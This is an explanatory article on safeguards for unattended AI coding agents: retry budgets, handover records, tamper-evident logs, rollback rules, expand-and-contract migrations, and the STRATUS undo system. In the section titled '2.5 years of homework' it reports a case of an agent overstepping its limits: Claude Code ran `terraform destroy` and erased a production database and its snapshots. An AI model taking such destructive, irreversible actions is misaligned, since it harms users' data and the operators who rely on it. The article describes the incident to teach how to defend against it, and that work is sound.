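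Let R be the number of repairs allowed in the whole run, and let m₁ to mₙ be the attempt limits of the n steps. Then:

attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

The run consists of a first pass and at most R repair passes, and each step has a limit on its attempts per pass. With four steps, three attempts per step and R = 2, the maximum is 3 × 12 = 36 attempts. If each attempt may take ten minutes and the steps run one after another, that is six hours plus the time for checks. The engineer can work this out before leaving the run overnight. The actual number of attempts is usually lower, because a repair restarts only the chosen step and those that depend on it. The formula assumes that every attempt ends, so each needs a time limit. It also leaves out any wait for a person's approval.

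R has to be a single budget for the whole run. Suppose each step instead had one repair of its own and got it back, along with its attempts, whenever it restarted. The code and migration steps could then restart each other forever:

1. The code step fails and uses its repair to restart the migration step.
2. The migration step fails and uses its repair to restart the code step, which gets its repair back.
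3. The code step fails and restarts the migration step, which gets its repair back. The run returns to point 2.

Neither step exceeds its limit, but the run never ends. A single counter that only goes down prevents this. Separate counters would also run out if nothing restored them, but a restart normally restores a step's other budgets, so it is easy to restore its counter by mistake too.

The harness must also keep the count on disk. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed this safeguard, the test run never finished, because a restart erased the count in memory.

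A run can also reach its limit without doing any work. While preparing their paper, the researchers had a loop that used up all its attempts every time. The agent program was returning empty output, and nothing in the records showed it.

### What to leave for the morning

A handover record should let the engineer, or a new agent session, continue without reading the whole transcript. If the agent stalls on the Oslo bug, the record might look like this:

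```yaml
ending: stalled; not done
stopped_by: no progress in 3 attempts; 7 of 10 used; 01:40
best_version: commit 9be21d4, from attempt 4
checks_on_best_version:
  passed: Oslo, Bergen and 611 older tests
  failed: one hidden test
  could_not_run: none
left_behind:
  - branch fix-postcode, not merged
  - 3 trial orders on the test shop, not cancelled
already_tried: adding zeros back in the form, in the database and on the label
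needed_next: someone who can read the hidden test
agents_view: other countries' postcodes may have different lengths
```

The harness should fill in every line except the last two or three, which depend on the agent's account. The `left_behind` line is easy to forget and can cause the most trouble. A half-applied migration or a locked table may block the next attempt or affect customers, even though the code never merged.

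The record separates failed checks from checks that could not run, because the two require different responses. Bhardwaj and colleagues end a run as `HALT` when the work did not pass within its budget and as `ERROR` when the gate could not judge it. More attempts by the agent might help after a `HALT`, but after an `ERROR` somebody has to repair the gate.

To support this summary, the harness needs a log with one entry per attempt. Each entry should record the check's command, exit code and last lines of output, the budget used, and whether the agent actually ran. In the log kept by Bhardwaj and colleagues, each entry also contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so if someone edits an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. The last entry, which holds the final verdict, has no later entry to protect it, so the harness should copy its fingerprint somewhere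 the agent cannot write. Test output can contain customers' details, which the harness has to remove before it computes the fingerprints because deleting them later would look like tampering.

### A rollback condition for the Oslo fix

Suppose the agent succeeds and the fix starts going live at 02:40. The harness needs a written rollback condition before the release begins, because nobody will be awake at 03:00 to decide whether an error rate is high enough to justify a rollback.

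```yaml
signal: share of checkout requests that fail on the new version
threshold: above 2 percent (the old version fails 0.1 percent)
window: the last 20 minutes
minimum_sample: 200 requests
roll_back_at_once_if: 5 trial orders in a row fail
action: send all traffic to the old version and block new releases
restored_when:
  - every copy that receives traffic returns the old commit
  - a trial order from Bergen succeeds
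  - at most 1 of the next 200 requests fails
if_not_restored: wake the engineer
record_as: rolled back; not done
```

Without a minimum sample, a single failure in the first ten requests would be a 10 percent failure rate and end a good release. With 200 requests, five failures are needed to meet the condition, and a version that fails at the old rate would produce that many in only about two of every million windows. The rule about trial orders covers a version too broken to be worth waiting for 200 requests. Brooker (2022) likewise recommends measuring the wait between release stages in hours, requests or both.

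The old version should keep running during the bake time. In a blue/green deployment, AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* explains, the harness can then return to it by redirecting traffic, with nothing to start up. At the shop, the night might go like this:

1. At 02:40, half the shop's traffic, about ten requests a minute, starts going to the new version.
2. By 03:00, 14 of its 200 requests have failed. The harness sends all traffic to the old version without looking for the cause. AWS gives the same advice, to limit the harm to customers even before knowing whether the release is responsible.
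3. At 03:02, every copy that receives traffic returns the old commit, and the Bergen order succeeds. An Oslo order fails, as it did the day before, which is further evidence that the old version is back.
4. By 03:12, the old version has handled 200 more requests without a failure, so the rollback is complete.
5. The harness opens a pull request to revert the fix. The main branch still contains it, and the next ordinary deployment would bring the fault back.

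In the morning, the engineer finds that customers who chose a parcel locker got an error because the search for nearby lockers still required the postcode to be a number.

At 03:12 the shop is healthy and the rollback command has exited with code 0, but the harness has to record the run as not done because the completion criterion is still false. If it recorded success, it would close the bug report and start any task that was waiting for the fix, such as an email telling people in Oslo that they can order again.

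Recording an ordinary failure is also risky, because the harness might then let the agent retry without limit. Each bad release in this example causes 14 failed requests, and an agent that released a new version every half hour could repeat that nine times before eight o'clock. Each release is also another chance for a bad version to pass the checks. A reasonable limit is one more release that night, and only after the agent has written a test that reproduces the new failure. For migrations, AWS calls for a review within 48 hours of any rollback, whatever the outcome.

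### How far each change can be undone

| Change | Way back | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code that is not live | Revert the commit | Later changes that rely on it |
| Configuration | Restore the old values and restart whatever reads them | What happened in the meantime, such as orders at the wrong price |
| Release | Send traffic to the old version | Data that the new version wrote |
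| Database schema | Remove what the change added, or recreate what it removed | A recreated column is empty |
| Data | Restore a backup or saved values | The backup lacks everything customers did after it |
| Messages, payments and parcels | None; send a correction, a refund or a recall | The customer has already read the message or paid |

The harness can leave the first three to the agent if somebody has tested how to reverse them. It should delay outside effects until the release has passed its bake time. For example, the agent can put emails in an outbox, and the harness can send them once the checks pass. Each payment should carry an identifier that stays the same across attempts, so the payment company can recognize a repeat instead of charging the customer twice.

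### Why the old code may not bring back the old data

In the 20 minutes it ran, the new version accepted nine orders from Oslo and saved their postcodes as text. If the old version converts postcodes to numbers when it prints labels, those nine parcels will be addressed to "150". The rollback restored the program but did not change the orders, so the harness has to find them and hold them back from the warehouse.

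According to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, the most common reason for being unable to roll back is a change of protocol, meaning the form in which programs store or exchange data. For example, if a new version starts compressing the data it saves, the old version cannot read that data after a rollback.

Changing one number in a release can break connections between servers, both while the release is going out and during a rollback. Suppose servers signal each other every five seconds to show that they are running, and close the connection if no signal arrives in time. If a release changes the interval to ten seconds, servers on the old version will drop their connections to servers on the new one.

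AWS avoids this by splitting such a change into two releases. To move stored data from the XML format to JSON, for example:

- The first release, Prepare, teaches every server to read both formats, but they all still write XML. A rollback is safe because no JSON exists yet.
- The second release, Activate, makes the servers write JSON. A rollback returns them to the Prepare version, which can read both.

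The team can undo either release alone but not both, because the original version cannot read JSON. AWS usually waits a few days between the two releases. It also confirms that every server has the Prepare version, since some deployment tools report success when only a minimum number of servers are healthy. An unattended run should therefore carry out at most one release a night.

Expand-and-contract applies the same idea to a database schema. Suppose the shop stores postcodes in a numeric column and needs to change to text:

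| Step | Change | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expand | Add an empty text column beside the numeric one | Leave the new column unused |
| 2. Write both | The code fills both columns and still reads the old one | Return to the previous code |
| 3. Backfill | Copy earlier postcodes into the text column, with their zeros | Clear the copies and repeat |
| 4. Switch | The code reads the text column and still fills both | Return to the code from step 2 |
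| 5. Contract | The code stops using the numeric column, and the team deletes it | Restore a backup |

If the shop goes back from step 2 to the original code, new orders will fill only the numeric column, and the text column will have gaps. The harness then has to repeat the backfill before it tries again. Rolling back is easy until step 5 deletes the old column, so the agent's contract should end at step 4, and the deletion should wait until the engineer is sure she won't need that column.

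AWS tests whether it can roll back a new version before releasing it. It installs the new version on about half the servers in a test environment, then on all of them, and then rolls back in the same stages, with realistic traffic throughout. Each stage lasts long enough for every interface and scheduled job to run at least once. AWS had earlier missed faults because one test environment had a single server for each service and another updated all its servers at once, so the old and new versions never ran side by side.

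### Fixing forward, and changes that others build on

Rolling back is a better default overnight than fixing forward, which means releasing a repair on top of the faulty version, because the old version's behavior is known and a hurried repair may add a second fault. Fixing forward is better when rolling back would do more harm, for example because the old version cannot read orders placed since the release, or because the release closed a security hole that attackers are using. A forward fix has to pass the same gate as the original change, plus a test for the new fault. If the fault is in one feature with its own off switch, turning that feature off may be quicker and safer than rolling back or fixing forward.

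A revert also becomes harder when other people have built on the change. Suppose that at 02:50 a colleague merges a new invoice layout that assumes postcodes are text. Git may revert the Oslo fix without a conflict, but the invoices will then break. The harness should therefore test the revert like any other change, applying it to the latest main branch and running all the tests before merging.

If those tests fail, the run should stop and hand over to the people who own the work. They have to decide whether to revert the colleague's work too, newest change first, or repair the original fix. Customers don't have to wait for that decision, because the servers can keep running the old version while the main branch contains the new code.

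Merging a branch again after its merge was reverted can also fail to restore the fix. If the project uses ordinary merge commits, the agent's original commits remain in the main branch's history, so the second merge adds only newer commits. To restore the original changes, the agent has to revert the revert before merging again.

### 2.5 years of homework

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev started to deploy changes to a website, with Claude Code running Terraform. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he describes how the agent wiped all the production infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, the course platform he founded. The loss included a database with 2.5 years of students' homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The database's automated snapshots were gone too.

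Several decisions led to this. Grigorev was moving a second site to AWS and wanted it to share the platform's infrastructure. Claude advised against that, according to Tom's Hardware, but he didn't think two separate setups were worth the cost. *What happens when you let an AI agent loose* recounts that he had also changed computers without bringing the Terraform state file, which records which real servers and databases belong to a configuration. Without that file, Terraform treats existing systems as missing. Fortune (2026) reports that because of the setup mistake, the automation misidentified what was safe to delete and erased the production system instead of only removing duplicates. The final command was `terraform destroy`, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

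Terraform could have rebuilt the servers and an empty database from the configuration, but the configuration doesn't contain the students' work. The snapshots would have been the way to restore it. Grigorev had to upgrade his AWS support plan, which adds 10 percent to his costs, and AWS staff helped him restore the database. The recovery took about 24 hours.

Grigorev was working with the agent that evening, but his presence did not prevent the damage. A completion gate would not have prevented it either, because it runs after the damage is done. Protection has to be in place before the command runs. An agent's account should have no permission to delete databases or their backups, and at least one backup should be in a separate account. The harness can also check Terraform's plan before applying it and stop if the plan would delete anything that holds data.

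### Agents with a built-in undo

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a set of agents that repair failures in cloud systems without human help, and gave it a rule meant to prevent such damage. Two of its four agents, for detection and diagnosis, can only read. A third tries to repair the failure, and a fourth undoes its work if necessary. Each repair is a transaction with four stages:

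1. The harness records the current state.
2. The repair agent runs a plan of at most 20 commands, and no other agent may change anything meanwhile.
3. The harness measures the severity of the failure as a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
4. If severity is no higher than before, the change stays. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, newest first.

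Chen and colleagues prove by induction that the system never ends a transaction in a worse state than the agents found it in, a property they call Transactional No-Regression. A successful repair leaves severity the same or lower, an undo restores the earlier state, and reading changes nothing.

The proof assumes that every undo is exact. To support this, STRATUS refuses or replaces commands it cannot reverse. For example, instead of deleting a file, it moves the file to a backup volume. Such a rule might have saved Grigorev's database. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not recognize every destructive command, and that a perfect undo is hard when an application keeps its own data or interacts with outside systems.

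The guarantee also covers only the state at the end of a transaction. In one of their examples, a repair with a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. Other agents never see this temporary increase, but customers would experience it. Severity doesn't account for lost data either, so a repair that cleared an alert by deleting orders would count as an improvement if the refusal rule missed it.

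Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks of simulated cloud failures, with the model GPT-4o.

| | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% solved | 50.0% solved |
| Best other agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS with one attempt only | 15.4% | |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | |

The last two rows are the best evidence for undo. Retrying from wherever the previous attempt left the system solved three problems, one more than a single attempt did, while retrying from a restored state solved nine. With only 13 problems the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large. The retries slowed STRATUS to an average of 812 seconds per problem, compared with 223 for the best other agent. It could retry up to nine times, and it retried at least five times on more than 30 percent of the problems. A live shop should allow far fewer retries,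 because they can harm people there in a way they can't in a simulation.

The ITBench result is weaker. In eight of its problems, STRATUS restarted the failing parts one by one, which worked because restarting cleared the benchmark's artificial faults. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong configuration.

Two later projects cite STRATUS: *SREGym* (2026), a live benchmark for operations agents, and *AOI* (2026), which uses failed diagnosis runs as training material. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, reviews STRATUS alongside four agent systems reportedly used in production. For one of these, DualLane, the reported figure for agent-induced errors was still 7.1 percent after more than a year. According to the survey, every production report comes from the company that built the agent, and nobody has independently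 replicated the results.
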